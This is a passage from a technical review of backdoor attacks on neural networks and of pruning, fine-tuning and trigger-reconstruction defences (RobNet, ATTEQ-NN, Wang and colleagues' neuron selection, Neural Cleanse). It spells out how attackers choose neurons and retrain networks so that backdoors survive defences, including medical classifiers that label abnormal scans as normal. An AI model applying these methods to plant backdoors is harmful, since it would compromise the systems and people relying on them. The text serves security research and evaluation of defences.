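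| Comparison | Neuron used | Clean accuracy | Attack success, known people | Attack success, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Largest weight sum | 71.7 | 91.6 | 100 |
| | Picked at random | 57.3 | 47.4 | 99.7 |
| Position | Internal neuron | 78.0 | 100 | 100 |
| | Output neuron of the target class | 78.0 | 18.7 | 39.7 |
| Number | One | 71.7 | 86.8 | 100 |
| | Two | 71.5 | 81.3 | 100 |
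| | The whole layer | 62.2 | 53.4 | 100 |

The trigger search raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight sum from 0 to 107. The activation of a randomly chosen neuron stayed at 0, yet the backdoor still worked on 99.7% of strangers' faces. Retraining must have linked the trigger to the target class in some other way. The choice of neuron mattered mainly for faces of people the network already recognised, where the backdoor has to override a correct answer without damaging the rest of the network.

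This is weak evidence for the rule, because it compares one good neuron with one that the trigger could not excite at all. An average neuron might have done much better than the random one. In the speech network, clean accuracy was about 97% and attack success was 100% whether the researchers used one neuron, two or a whole layer. They explain that this network is much smaller and that most of its neurons are easy to excite. The rule therefore seems to matter most in large networks, where an attacker who picks at random may get a neuron that the trigger cannot excite.

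The choice of layer also affects pruning. A neuron close to the input receives information from only a small part of the picture, and one close to the output leaves few layers to retrain, so the best results came from layers in between. The chosen neuron and the random neuron it was compared with were both in a fully connected layer, after all the convolutional ones. The defence in *Fine-Pruning* prunes only the last convolutional layer, so it would leave the chosen neuron in place whatever its rank, although it might delete some of the channels through which the trigger activates it.

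### RobNet: large weights and large activations

By 2021, attackers were taking pruning into account when they chose neurons. In *Defense-Resistant Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Outsourced Cloud Environment*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider a malicious cloud provider who trains a network for a user and expects the user to check it for backdoors. Their attack, RobNet, selects neurons with large weights and large activations, then computes a trigger that activates them as strongly as possible. It also trains the network with the trigger in several positions, so that the backdoor still works if the trigger shifts slightly.

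They tested RobNet on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), against pruning and three methods that look for signs of a backdoor in a network or its inputs. They report that RobNet had a higher attack success rate and resisted the defences better than BadNets and Hidden Backdoors, an attack whose poisoned training pictures show no visible trigger.

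Some of the same researchers later published a more detailed comparison in *ATTEQ-NN* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2022). They ranked neurons by their mean activation on clean pictures and pruned the least active first. The success rates of BadNets and the Trojaning Attack fell steeply, while RobNet's stayed high. On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), the Trojaning Attack and RobNet had both succeeded on more than 95% of triggered pictures before pruning, so the difference was not just due to the Trojaning Attack starting out weaker. On a set of flower photographs in two resolutions and a set of larger photographs called ImageNette, the Trojaning Attack succeeded on only 27.5% to 37.8% of triggered pictures even without a defence, so its failure after pruning means little.

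Choosing a neuron for its large weights did not protect it from a defender who ranks neurons by activation, because a neuron with large weights can still have a low average activation on clean inputs. The neuron in the face experiment produced 0 on the picture from which the trigger search began, though one picture does not establish that its average was low.

RobNet differs from the Trojaning Attack in more than its choice of neuron, so its survival could have another cause. But Gong and colleagues used the same selection rule in ATTEQ-NN, an attack with a faint trigger placed where the network's attention is strongest, and it also survived. When they pruned until clean accuracy fell to 80%, the attack still succeeded on more than 82% of triggered pictures in every dataset. For traffic signs, clean accuracy started at about 97%, so this meant a loss of 17 points, far more than the 4 points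 in *Fine-Pruning*. (The CIFAR-100 network started at about 75%, so the threshold there was presumably relative to its original accuracy.) The same researchers designed both surviving attacks, so the evidence would be stronger if it came from others.

Gong and colleagues say the rule they took from RobNet chooses the neuron that pictures of the target class activate most. This is slightly different from choosing a neuron with a high average activation over all clean pictures. Suppose a neuron averages 4.0 on one traffic sign and 0 on the other 42. If all signs are equally common, its overall mean is 4.0/43, or about 0.09, and a defender would prune it early. The rule protects the backdoor only if the neuron also responds to other classes. The neurons chosen in these tests probably did, since the backdoors survived even in networks with 43 or 100 classes.

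### The argument that high-ranked neurons survive

The case for using a high-ranked neuron has three premises and a conclusion:

- Pruning deletes the lowest-ranked neurons first.
- It stops when clean accuracy has fallen by the accuracy budget.
- High-ranked neurons do much of the network's normal work.
- A defender would therefore have to give up more accuracy than the budget allows to reach a backdoor in a high-ranked neuron, and the backdoor survives.

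Let $A_k$ be the clean accuracy after $k$ deletions, $B$ the accuracy budget, and $p$ the position of the backdoor neuron in the defender's ranking, counted from the bottom. If accuracy only falls as pruning goes on, the backdoor survives when

$$A_0 - A_p > B.$$

Most of this loss comes from the $p-1$ neurons that the defender deletes before reaching the backdoor neuron, which may contribute little to clean accuracy. If so, a defender with some other reason to suspect the backdoor neuron could delete it alone and lose almost no clean accuracy. The neurons ranked below it therefore protect it only while the defender prunes in that order.

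### Does pruning always start with the neurons the attacker expects?

A defender can rank neurons in several ways. Wang and colleagues list mean activation, mean weight and the number of inputs for which a neuron's output is not zero. (Their own attack selects neurons from nearer the middle of the ranking.) An attacker may choose a neuron by one score while the defender uses another, as happened with the Trojaning Attack in the 2022 tests. RobNet's combination of large weights and large activations is safer for the attacker because it allows for two possible rankings.

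The defender may also start by removing the neurons with the highest activations. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a defence based on the observation that triggered pictures greatly increase the largest activation in the last convolutional layer. The defence removes neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at the highest value that clean pictures produce, about 32.3 in a network for German traffic signs, and the defender gradually lowers it while accuracy on clean pictures stays high.

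This defence could remove a neuron early if the trigger was designed to excite it as strongly as possible. The threshold is hard to set, since a low one would also remove neurons that respond strongly to ordinary pictures. Triggered inputs would help, because the backdoor neuron may not stand out on clean pictures alone, but a defender usually has none.

### How firm is the accuracy budget?

A fixed budget favours the attacker, but a defender who can retrain need not keep to it. With enough clean data, the defender could prune past the budget, delete some high-ranked neurons, and repair the network by retraining, as Hu and colleagues did when compressing theirs. The defender then has to accept only the loss that remains after retraining, which may be much smaller than $A_0 - A_p$.

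The argument that neurons with large weights survive pruning is strongest when the user can prune but has too little data or computing power to retrain. The speech experiment in *Fine-Pruning* may be an example.

### Do high-ranked neurons do the network's normal work?

Neurons with large weights are more important on average, since Li and colleagues found that deleting the largest filters did more damage than deleting the smallest. This doesn't mean that every neuron with a large weight sum is important, but in the formula for survival, it is enough that the neurons ranked below the backdoor are important as a group.

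Sharing a useful neuron can also hurt the attacker by lowering clean accuracy. Liu, Ma and colleagues found that smaller triggers lowered it more. The face network's clean accuracy fell from 78% to 55.2% with a trigger covering 4% of the picture and to 72.0% with one covering 7%, but it did not fall with one covering 10%. A larger trigger is easier for the network to tell apart from an ordinary face, but it is also easier for a person to notice.

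RobNet lost less clean accuracy. In the tests by Gong and colleagues, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.4%, compared with 90.0% for BadNets with the same share of poisoned pictures. On traffic signs, it was 97.4%, compared with 96.2% for BadNets. A user would have trouble recognising an attack from differences this small.

### What fine-tuning does to an active neuron

The survival argument applies only to pruning, and fine-tuning may still disable a backdoor in an active neuron. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of the attacked networks for 50 passes through 10% of the clean training data. This made every earlier attack in their comparison ineffective, including RobNet.

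They also tested Neural Attention Distillation, in which the defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data and then trains the original to match the copy's internal responses. The table shows attack success rates before and after this defence, in per cent.

| Dataset | Trojaning Attack | RobNet | ATTEQ-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.9 → 23.1 | 95.6 → 10.8 | 99.8 → 99.2 |
| GTSRB | 98.1 → 7.3 | 99.5 → 5.4 | 99.8 → 90.1 |
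| CIFAR-100 | 95.6 → 16.7 | 99.5 → 9.5 | 99.6 → 94.2 |

RobNet's 10.8% is about what random guessing would produce on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The defence lowered clean accuracy by only about one point. These results are consistent with the attacker's dilemma described in 2018.

ATTEQ-NN is an exception, because it uses RobNet's rule for choosing a neuron and yet keeps its backdoor. Gong and colleagues credit a change in training, which alternates between rounds with only clean data and rounds that include poisoned examples. They think this leaves the attacked network so similar to a clean one that fine-tuning changes it little. Zhu and colleagues later found that fine-tuning barely changes a network that already fits its clean data well, which is consistent with this explanation. The choice of neuron seems to affect whether a backdoor survives pruning, while surviving fine-tuning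 seems to depend more on how the attacker trains the network. Gong and colleagues tested pruning and fine-tuning separately, so their results do not show how ATTEQ-NN would perform against the two in sequence.

### Can a defender notice the large weights?

The Trojaning Attack selects the neuron that had the largest weight sum in its layer before the attacker changed the network. Every layer has such a neuron, so its rank alone is not suspicious. Retraining then strengthens the neuron's link to the target class. A user who could compare the network with the original might spot this change, but a user who has only the altered copy needs some idea of what normal weights look like. Defences from 2022 onwards get this by comparing neurons within a layer, and they prune those with outlying weights, so large weights can reveal the backdoor.

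### A backdoor in neurons the network hardly uses

*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, each train a copy of the same network on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which averages them. The paper assumes the attacker controls one client. The attacker's main problem is that the other clients' updates gradually overwrite the backdoor.

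They therefore put the backdoor in parts of the network that ordinary training seldom changes. They call these parts redundant neurons, although each is a single weight and not a whole neuron in the usual sense. The attacker watches the shared network for several rounds and records the largest change in each weight:

$$\varepsilon_i = \max\left\{|G^{t}_{w_i} - G^{t-1}_{w_i}|,\ \dots,\ |G^{t-\tau+1}_{w_i} - G^{t-\tau}_{w_i}|\right\},$$

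where $G^t_{w_i}$ is the value of weight $i$ in round $t$ and $\tau$ is the number of rounds observed. A low $\varepsilon_i$ marks a weight as redundant. From the redundant weights, the attacker keeps those that have a strong influence on the network's response to the trigger and little influence on its response to normal inputs.

That second selection was necessary because some redundant weights were almost useless for a backdoor. Their connections to the surrounding neurons were too weak to affect the output much. Liu, Ma and colleagues preferred large weights for the same reason.

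The attack used less than a fifth of the network's weights and reached a success rate above 88% at the end of training on all four tasks: detecting retinal disease, recognising faces, predicting loan outcomes and spotting malicious comments. On the retinal task, it changed about 15% of the weights and reduced clean accuracy by 2.6 points in the round of the attack.

By the survival argument, pruning should remove this backdoor early. When Shi and colleagues pruned the retinal network in order of mean activation, attack success did drop sharply once they had deleted more than 40% of the neurons. A backdoor spread across the whole network was less sensitive to pruning. They still count pruning as a failed defence because clean accuracy also fell noticeably. The networks in *Fine-Pruning*, by contrast, had kept most of their accuracy after losing over 60% of the pruned layer.

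Their explanation is that each client has only part of the data. A neuron that looks inactive on one client's pictures may be important for another's, so the defender deletes useful neurons along with the backdoor. This is plausible when clients have very different data, but in the retinal experiment the data had the same distribution across all ten clients. A tenth of the pictures should therefore have given a reasonable ranking, unless the sample was too small. Perhaps this network had less spare capacity. Fine-tuning is the usual way to repair a pruned network, but Shi and colleagues left it out of the reported results because fine-tuning on one client's data greatly reduced accuracy.

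They argue that pruning the smallest weights would not help either, because their rule selects weights that have changed little, regardless of size, and the attack may then enlarge those weights.

The federated case shows that a backdoor neuron can survive pruning without a high rank. The condition $A_0 - A_p > B$ can also hold for a low-ranked neuron if the defender ranks neurons poorly or the network has little spare capacity, because accuracy then falls early. This protection is weaker than RobNet's, however, because a defender with representative clean data could rank the neurons better and would probably remove the backdoor within the budget.

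The two attacks also have to survive different changes to the network. RobNet's attacker delivers a finished network and expects the user to prune it, so neurons that clean inputs activate are a better choice. In federated learning, the other clients keep training the network on clean data after the attack, much as a defender does in fine-tuning, so a backdoor lasts longer in weights that this training rarely changes.

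## An attack that ranks neurons as the defender does, 2020

In January 2020, Wang and colleagues published an attack that looks for neurons able to withstand both pruning and the fine-tuning that may follow it. The attacker prunes a clean network as a defender would and identifies the neurons that the defender could not reach without losing too much accuracy. The attacker then builds the backdoor around some of those neurons.

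They call this step ranking-based neuron selection, and they look for neurons with a low rank, "but not too low".

### Altering a model that others will build on

The attack targets transfer learning, in which a user downloads a large trained network (the Teacher), keeps its early layers and trains only the later ones to produce a network for a new task (the Student). Gu and colleagues made their Swedish traffic-sign network this way. The attacker alters the Teacher before the user downloads it. The attacker knows the Teacher's weights and which layers the user will keep, but has only similar public data, not the original training data. Wang and colleagues also consider a stronger attacker who can interfere with the Student's training.

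The layers that the user keeps unchanged are useful to the attacker. Let $h(x)$ be the activations at the last of these layers and $g$ the layers after it. Suppose the trigger makes a picture $x$ produce the same activations there as a picture $x'$ of the target class:

$$h(x + \text{trigger}) = h(x') \;\Rightarrow\; g(h(x + \text{trigger})) = g(h(x')).$$

The Student then gives both pictures the same label, however the user trains $g$. A real trigger produces only an approximate match, so the user's training can still affect whether the labels agree.

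### How the attacker selects neurons

Wang and colleagues look for neurons that are neither dormant nor very active, to avoid the attacker's dilemma of 2018. These neurons are active often enough that the network needs them, but not so often that fine-tuning changes them much.

The gradient formula for a ReLU neuron shows why such neurons might exist. An input that leaves the neuron inactive contributes nothing to the gradient. If a share $p$ of the clean inputs activates the neuron, the average gradient for one of its incoming weights is therefore

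$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial w} = p\,\bar g,$$

where $L_i$ is the error on input $i$ and $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the inputs that do activate the neuron. If $\bar g$ is the same for two neurons, one that responds to 5% of inputs gets a tenth of the gradient of one that responds to 50%. In practice $\bar g$ varies, and a neuron that responds rarely may still matter a great deal when it does. The attacker therefore has to check how much each neuron changes.

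The selection has three phases:

1. **Ranking.** The attacker runs clean public data through the network and gives every neuron a score. This is the mean activation in the experiments, although the method also allows other scores, such as mean weight.
2. **Trial pruning.** The attacker deletes the lowest-ranked neurons a few at a time and measures accuracy after each round. The candidates are the neurons whose deletion leaves accuracy between an upper limit $\alpha_1$ and a lower limit $\alpha_2$, by default 90% and 70%. The trial ends when accuracy falls below the lower limit.
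3. **Trial fine-tuning.** The attacker retrains the original network on clean data and rejects any candidate that changes by more than a third limit, $\alpha_3$, which is 10% by default.

If the attacker deletes one neuron at a time, the selected set is

$$S = \{\, j_k : \alpha_2 \le A_k \le \alpha_1 \ \text{ and } \ \Delta_{j_k} \le \alpha_3 \,\},$$

where $j_k$ is the neuron deleted at step $k$, $A_k$ the accuracy after that deletion, and $\Delta_{j_k}$ the change in the neuron during the trial fine-tuning.

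### The rule applied to six neurons

In the six-neuron example, suppose nobody has added a backdoor yet and E is just a dormant neuron. The network starts with an accuracy of 95%, and the attacker prunes it by mean activation.

| Neuron deleted | Accuracy afterwards | Position relative to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| F | 95% | Above 90% |
| E | 95% | Above 90% |
| D | 92% | Above 90% |
| C | 80% | Between 90% and 70% |
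| B | 45% | Below 70%, so the trial ends |

C is the only candidate. If it also passes the fine-tuning check, the attacker builds the backdoor around it. A defender who accepts a loss of 4 points will later delete F, E and D, then stop, leaving C in place. Under the other selection rules, the attacker would have chosen B, which has the largest weight sum, or A, which has the highest mean activation.

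C is in the middle of this small layer, but in a real network the selected neurons may rank higher. Liu and colleagues found that about 84% of the neurons in one layer were dormant in the face network with their pruning-aware backdoor. In a layer like that, accuracy starts to fall only after most of the neurons are removed, so a neuron that meets the limits ranks above all the dormant ones. Its activation is low only compared with that of the other neurons the network uses.

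### The other two parts of the attack

After selecting neurons, the attacker searches for a trigger that activates them strongly, as in the Trojaning Attack. A defender may filter inputs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on clean data tends to reconstruct unfamiliar patterns badly, which can destroy or expose a trigger, so the search also favours triggers that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

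The attacker then retrains the network much as in the pruning-aware attack, teaching the backdoor to a pruned copy and then restoring the deleted neurons. Wang and colleagues call this defence-aware retraining. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they generate artificial training inputs from the network itself and change only weights that strongly affect triggered inputs but have little effect on clean ones.

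The full attack combines a new rule for choosing neurons with two techniques that existed in 2018, a trigger designed for chosen neurons and a form of pruning-aware training. To judge the new rule, we need to know how much each part contributes to the result.

### Faces, heartbeats and brain scans

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on face images, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and brain MRI scans. The face network was a VGG-16 trained on 2.6 million pictures of about 2,600 people. Two networks classified ECG heartbeats into five types, one from two-dimensional images and the other from the signal as a one-dimensional series. A fourth network detected tumours in the MRI scans. In the medical tasks, the trigger was meant to make the network classify an abnormal heartbeat or scan as normal.

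They measured attack success on the data used to train the networks and on other data. For faces, the other data came from a separate public collection. For the medical tasks, it was a fifth of the dataset that they had set aside. These are the results without any defence, in per cent:

| Network | Attack success, original data | Attack success, other data | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 96.8 | 100 | 74.2 |
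| ECG, two-dimensional | 94.7 | 99.8 | 78.2 |
| ECG, one-dimensional | 91.3 | 98.4 | 90.8 |
| Brain MRI | 93.2 | 99.2 | 76.1 |

The abstract gives a classification accuracy of 98.4% for images, meaning that the face network kept 98.4% of its original accuracy of about 75%.

The attack succeeded more often on the other data in all four networks, just as the Trojaning Attack had worked better on strangers' faces.

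The brain-scan dataset had only 253 images, which the researchers expanded to 2,065 by making altered copies. They did not test the brain-scan network against pruning, so the evidence that the backdoor survives pruning comes only from the face and ECG networks.

The attack was also quick to prepare. Selecting the neurons took 3 to 19 minutes, and the whole procedure for the face network took less than five hours on a machine with four graphics cards.

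### Selected neurons against random ones

Wang and colleagues then ran ablations, removing one part of the attack at a time. The table combines two of these comparisons. Each success cell gives the rate on the original data, then on the other data. All figures are percentages.

| Version of the attack | Faces, success | Faces, clean accuracy | ECG, success | ECG, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
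| Full attack | 95.4 / 98.0 | 74.1 | 93.3 / 97.5 | 77.6 |
| Random neurons instead of selected ones | 48.2 / 72.1 | 71.6 | 45.1 / 71.4 | 75.9 |
| Selected neurons, no defence-aware retraining | 31.5 / 52.1 | 73.2 | 38.2 / 58.4 | 74.2 |

Using random neurons halved attack success on the original data and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that their selection can defeat pruning, but this comparison has the same weakness as the one for the Trojaning Attack. The trigger raised the selected neuron's value from 0 to about 100, while the random neuron stayed at 0. An attack that relies on a neuron the trigger cannot activate will do badly with or without pruning.

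A fairer test would compare the selected neurons with lower- and higher-ranked neurons that the trigger activates equally well. If pruning removed the lower-ranked neurons but not the selected ones, the difference would be due to rank. In the published comparison, some or all of the difference may be due to how easily the trigger could activate each neuron. None of the three selection phases measures this directly, although neurons that clean inputs sometimes activate may well be easier for a trigger to activate too.

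### How far a defender had to prune

An experiment that tracked attack success and clean accuracy during pruning provides stronger evidence. In the face network, attack success fell from 95.4% to nearly zero only after the defender had removed more than 86% of the neurons, when clean accuracy was already below 20%. In the ECG network, reducing attack success from 93.3% to 40% took clean accuracy below 40%, and neither network was of practical use at these accuracies.

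For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested a baseline attack without neuron selection or defence-aware retraining. Pruning cut its success rate to 10% while lowering clean accuracy by only 5%, similar to the results for ordinary backdoors in 2018.

The experiment shows that the complete attack can survive pruning by mean activation. But the pruning-aware attack achieved almost the same result on faces in 2018 without selecting neurons by rank, so retraining on a pruned network may explain much of this attack's survival too.

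### Selection alone did not protect the backdoor

The last row of the ablation table supports this explanation. When the attacker chose neurons that the defender was not supposed to reach but skipped defence-aware retraining, the attack succeeded under the defence on only 31.5% of triggered inputs for faces and 38.2% for ECGs.

Wang and colleagues do not explain why, but the signal from the neuron that responds to the trigger has to pass through later neurons to reach the output. Ordinary retraining may send it through neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, and pruning those breaks the connection even if the selected neuron survives. Retraining the network without its dormant neurons prevents this, because the signal has to go through neurons that the defender will keep.

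This assumes that the defender prunes more than one layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the defender does, because they rescale the scores within each layer, as Molchanov and colleagues did to compare neurons from different layers. Against a defender who prunes only the last convolutional layer, a signal in the later layers would be safe, and selection alone might work better.

The face results can be arranged by which of the two parts the attack included:

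| | No defence-aware retraining | With defence-aware retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by rank | 10% | 48.2% |
| Selection by rank | 31.5% | 95.4% |

In these figures, each part helps, retraining helps more, and the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains. However, the four figures may not come from the same test. The 10% comes from the pruning experiment, at a 5% loss of accuracy, while the 48.2% comes from the comparison with random neurons, where the researchers do not mention pruning the network.

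The 95.4% figure is doubtful as well. It appears as the full attack's success rate in the comparison with random neurons, in a test against autoencoder filtering, and in the test against pruning. It is also the success rate at the start of the pruning experiment, before any neurons are pruned. The ECG figure of 93.3% recurs in the same way. Either the defences left both rates unchanged to one decimal place, or the researchers measured the full attack once and reused the result. If they reused it, the ablation compares a weakened attack under pruning with a full attack that faced no pruning, and so exaggerates retraining's contribution.

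### Are the accuracy limits absolute?

The limits of 90% and 70% could refer to accuracy itself or to a share of the network's original accuracy. In the six-neuron example, the second reading gives limits of 85.5% and 66.5% accuracy, and C is the only candidate under either reading.

Whether the limits are absolute or relative matters a great deal in the experiments. Three of the four networks started with a clean accuracy between about 75% and 81%, which is already below the upper limit if that limit is absolute. In that case, the neurons deleted first would qualify, including dormant ones that any defender would remove. The rule makes sense only if the limits are relative, unless these networks were much more accurate on the public data used for the ranking. Wang and colleagues do not say which they mean, but elsewhere they express accuracy as a share of the original.

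On the relative reading, the limits for the face network are accuracies of about 68% and 53%. The attacker would choose neurons that a defender reaches only after losing at least 7 points of accuracy, so a defender with the 4-point budget of Liu and colleagues would not reach them. A defender who accepted a 15-point loss would delete some of them, though perhaps not all.

### Did the attack face pruning and fine-tuning together?

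Wang and colleagues designed the attack to withstand pruning, fine-tuning or both, but it is not clear that they tested it against both in sequence. They say their ablation of defence-aware retraining was tested with pruning and fine-tuning, but then discuss only pruning. Clean accuracy in the weakened attack was 73.2%, about 2 points below the original. This could mean that the defender pruned lightly, or that fine-tuning repaired the damage from pruning. If the defender did fine-tune, that may have caused some of the fall to 31.5%.

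The trial fine-tuning offers limited protection. The attacker measures how much a neuron changes in the clean network, but adding the backdoor can then change the gradients. A user may also fine-tune for longer or with different data. Even if the selected neuron hardly changes, fine-tuning can weaken its connection to the target class in later layers. The check may also fail to distinguish between neurons, because fine-tuning barely changed any of them in the network that Zhu and colleagues tested.

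In transfer learning, the attack is further protected if the user keeps the early layers unchanged, because training then cannot alter the neurons in those layers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of data poisoning and backdoors, lists this attack among those that fail when the user instead fine-tunes the entire model, and names backdoors that survive such fine-tuning as an open problem.

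### Guessing the defender's score

The attacker also has to guess how the defender will rank the neurons. If the defender ranks by weight, guessing the general type of score may be enough. *Convolution-Weight-Distribution Assumption* (2020) reports that several common measures of the size of a filter's weights produce almost the same ranking, so an attacker who expects one of them is prepared for the others.

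Scores of different types agree less well. Molchanov and colleagues compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s positions in the two rankings and $N$ is the number of neurons. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. For the six-neuron example, the correlation between mean activation and weight sum is 0.54. Most of the disagreement comes from E, which is second from the bottom by activation and second from the top by weight. C moves by only one place, so here the attacker's choice would also survive a defender who ranks by weight.

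The defender could instead rank neurons by how much damage deleting each one does. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.66 to 0.86 between a ranking of this kind and weight size on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. An attacker who had prepared for a ranking by weight would predict many neurons' positions roughly correctly, but could be wrong about the ones that carry the backdoor.

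Measuring the damage directly could also expose a flaw in the selection rule. The rule uses total accuracy after each deletion, which may have fallen because of neurons deleted earlier. *Defense against Backdoor Attacks via Identifying and Purifying Bad Neurons* (2022) gives the example of a clean neuron with low activation but very large outgoing weights. Pruning by activation deletes this neuron early, although the network needs it. If that deletion pushes accuracy below the attacker's upper limit, the next neurons in the ranking also qualify, even if the network hardly uses them. A defender who kept the important neuron could then delete the others, and so remove the backdoor, with little loss of accuracy.

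### What later researchers made of the attack

A peer-reviewed version by Wang and colleagues appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Services Computing* in May 2022. No other researchers seem to have published a replication. Surveys mostly describe the attack, and some simplify the selection rule. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes the selected neurons as having weights that are hard to change, which covers the fine-tuning check but not the accuracy limits. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) says the ranking is based on "neuron selection with associated weights", which could suggest that the attacker looks for large weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) lists all three parts of the attack and repeats the claim that they work on brain scans and heartbeats.

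Tests of other attacks provide some indirect support. In *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a backdoor trained in alternating rounds, like ATTEQ-NN, still succeeded more than 82% of the time after pruning by mean activation had reduced clean accuracy to 80%. The attack in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also avoids filters with low activation on clean inputs, and its success rate stayed at or above 81% after fine-pruning with a 5% loss of accuracy. Both results suggest that a backdoor can survive this kind of pruning, but neither paper tests whether neurons chosen between two accuracy limits work better than other active neurons.

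## Pruning by response to triggers and perturbations, 2019–2025

The attacks that survive pruning do so because the defender ranks neurons by their activation on clean inputs. From 2019, researchers developed rankings that use other evidence. Some methods compare a neuron's activations with and without a trigger. Others disturb the network and look for neurons whose disturbance produces the attacker's label, or for neurons that the network does not need for relearning its proper task. High activation on clean inputs is no longer enough to protect a backdoor neuron, although several of these methods would still miss some active neurons.

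### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who had the trigger could delete the neurons that respond to it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), try to reconstruct the trigger from the network itself. They reason that a backdoor lets a small patch change any picture's label to the attacker's target, while changing every picture to some other label should take a much larger patch.

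The defender takes each label $y_t$ in turn and searches for the smallest patch that produces it. A patch consists of a colour pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. At 0 the original pixel stays, and at 1 the pattern replaces it. The patched picture is

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta,$$

and the search looks for the $m$ and $\Delta$ that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

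over a set of clean pictures. Here $f(x')$ is the network's output, $\ell$ measures how far that output is from the label $y_t$, $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values and so the size of the patch, and $\lambda$ sets how much size counts. The researchers adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still changed the label of more than 99% of the pictures.

The result is one patch for each label. If one patch is far smaller than the others, its label is probably the attacker's target. The defender scores each patch by measuring how far its size is from the median and dividing by the typical distance (the median absolute deviation, multiplied by 1.4826). If a small patch scores above 2, the defender treats its label as suspicious.

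Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. Four had BadNets backdoors triggered by a white square. One of these read handwritten digits, one recognised German traffic signs and two recognised faces. The other two were face networks from the Trojaning Attack. Every backdoored network scored above 3, and every clean counterpart scored below 2. The method also flagged 23 harmless labels in a face network with 1,283 labels, and one in a Trojaning network.

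### Pruning the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger

With a reconstructed trigger, the defender can rank neurons by the difference

$$d_j = \bar a_j^{\,\text{trig}} - \bar a_j,$$

where $\bar a_j$ is neuron $j$'s mean activation on clean pictures and $\bar a_j^{\,\text{trig}}$ its mean on the same pictures with the reconstructed trigger. Pruning starts with the largest difference. In the six-neuron example, this ranking uses the column that the defender did not have before. Neuron E has a difference of 6.9, and no other neuron exceeds 0.1. If the attacker raises E's clean activation to 2.0, the difference is still 5.0 and E is still the first to go.

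This method can therefore find a backdoor in a high-ranked, normally active neuron, as long as the trigger raises the neuron's activation well above its normal level. Liu and colleagues had suggested suppressing neurons with the trigger as another way to share them. A suppressed neuron would have a negative difference, so the defender would have to rank neurons by absolute difference to find it.

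The defender can also measure how often the reconstructed trigger still works and stop pruning when it no longer does, which is a better stopping rule than the accuracy budget.

Wang, Yao and colleagues first pruned the second-to-last layer. In the traffic-sign network, removing 30% of its neurons reduced attack success to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points. The original and reconstructed triggers stopped working at about the same time, so the stopping rule would have worked well for the defender. The digit network and one of the face networks required pruning between 10% and 30% of neurons.

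In the face network with 1,283 labels, clean accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4% by the time pruning had reduced attack success to 1.6%. The layer had only 160 neurons, and many of those that responded to the trigger also helped classify clean inputs. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked much better and brought attack success below 1% in all four BadNets networks, while removing at most 8% of the layer's neurons and lowering clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points. A defender would not know in advance which layer to prune, but could try several and use the reconstructed trigger to measure the effect of each.

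These experiments also show that a backdoor can spread across many neurons. When the researchers kept only the 1% of neurons that responded most to the trigger and set the rest of the layer to zero, the attack still worked. Deleting that 1% did not stop the attack either, because lower-ranked neurons could still activate the backdoor.

### When the reconstructed trigger is not the attacker's

Pruning failed against the Trojaning Attack. When the trigger was a square in the corner, deleting 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. A defender following the stopping rule would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was almost gone.

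The search had found a different trigger that produced the same label. The mask values of the attacker's square summed to 3,481 and those of the reconstructed trigger to 311, and the two were in different parts of the picture. They also activated different neurons. Wang, Yao and colleagues took the 1% of neurons most important to each trigger and calculated the overlap by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. It was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets networks, but 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojaning networks. Wang, Yao and colleagues suspect that retraining the network around a chosen neuron also changes other neurons, so that a wide range of patterns can set off the backdoor. The search finds the smallest of these patterns, which need not use the attacker's neuron.

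So the ranking can find an active backdoor neuron only if the reconstructed trigger also activates it. In the Trojaning networks, the defender missed neurons because the reconstruction was wrong, not because of the neurons' rank by clean activation.

Fine-tuning worked much better against these two backdoors. Wang, Yao and colleagues trained each network for one pass over a tenth of its training data, with the reconstructed trigger added to some pictures and all of them correctly labelled. Attack success fell from 99.9% to 3.7% for the square trigger and from 97.6% to 0% for the watermark. Fine-tuning on clean pictures alone reduced it to 10.9% and 0%, but the BadNets backdoors still succeeded more than 93% of the time after the same treatment. This pattern resembles the attacker's dilemma of 2018.

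The reconstruction has other limits. For traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, triggers larger than 14 by 14 did not stand out from the patches reconstructed for harmless labels. When nine triggers led to the same label, one run found only one, but three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

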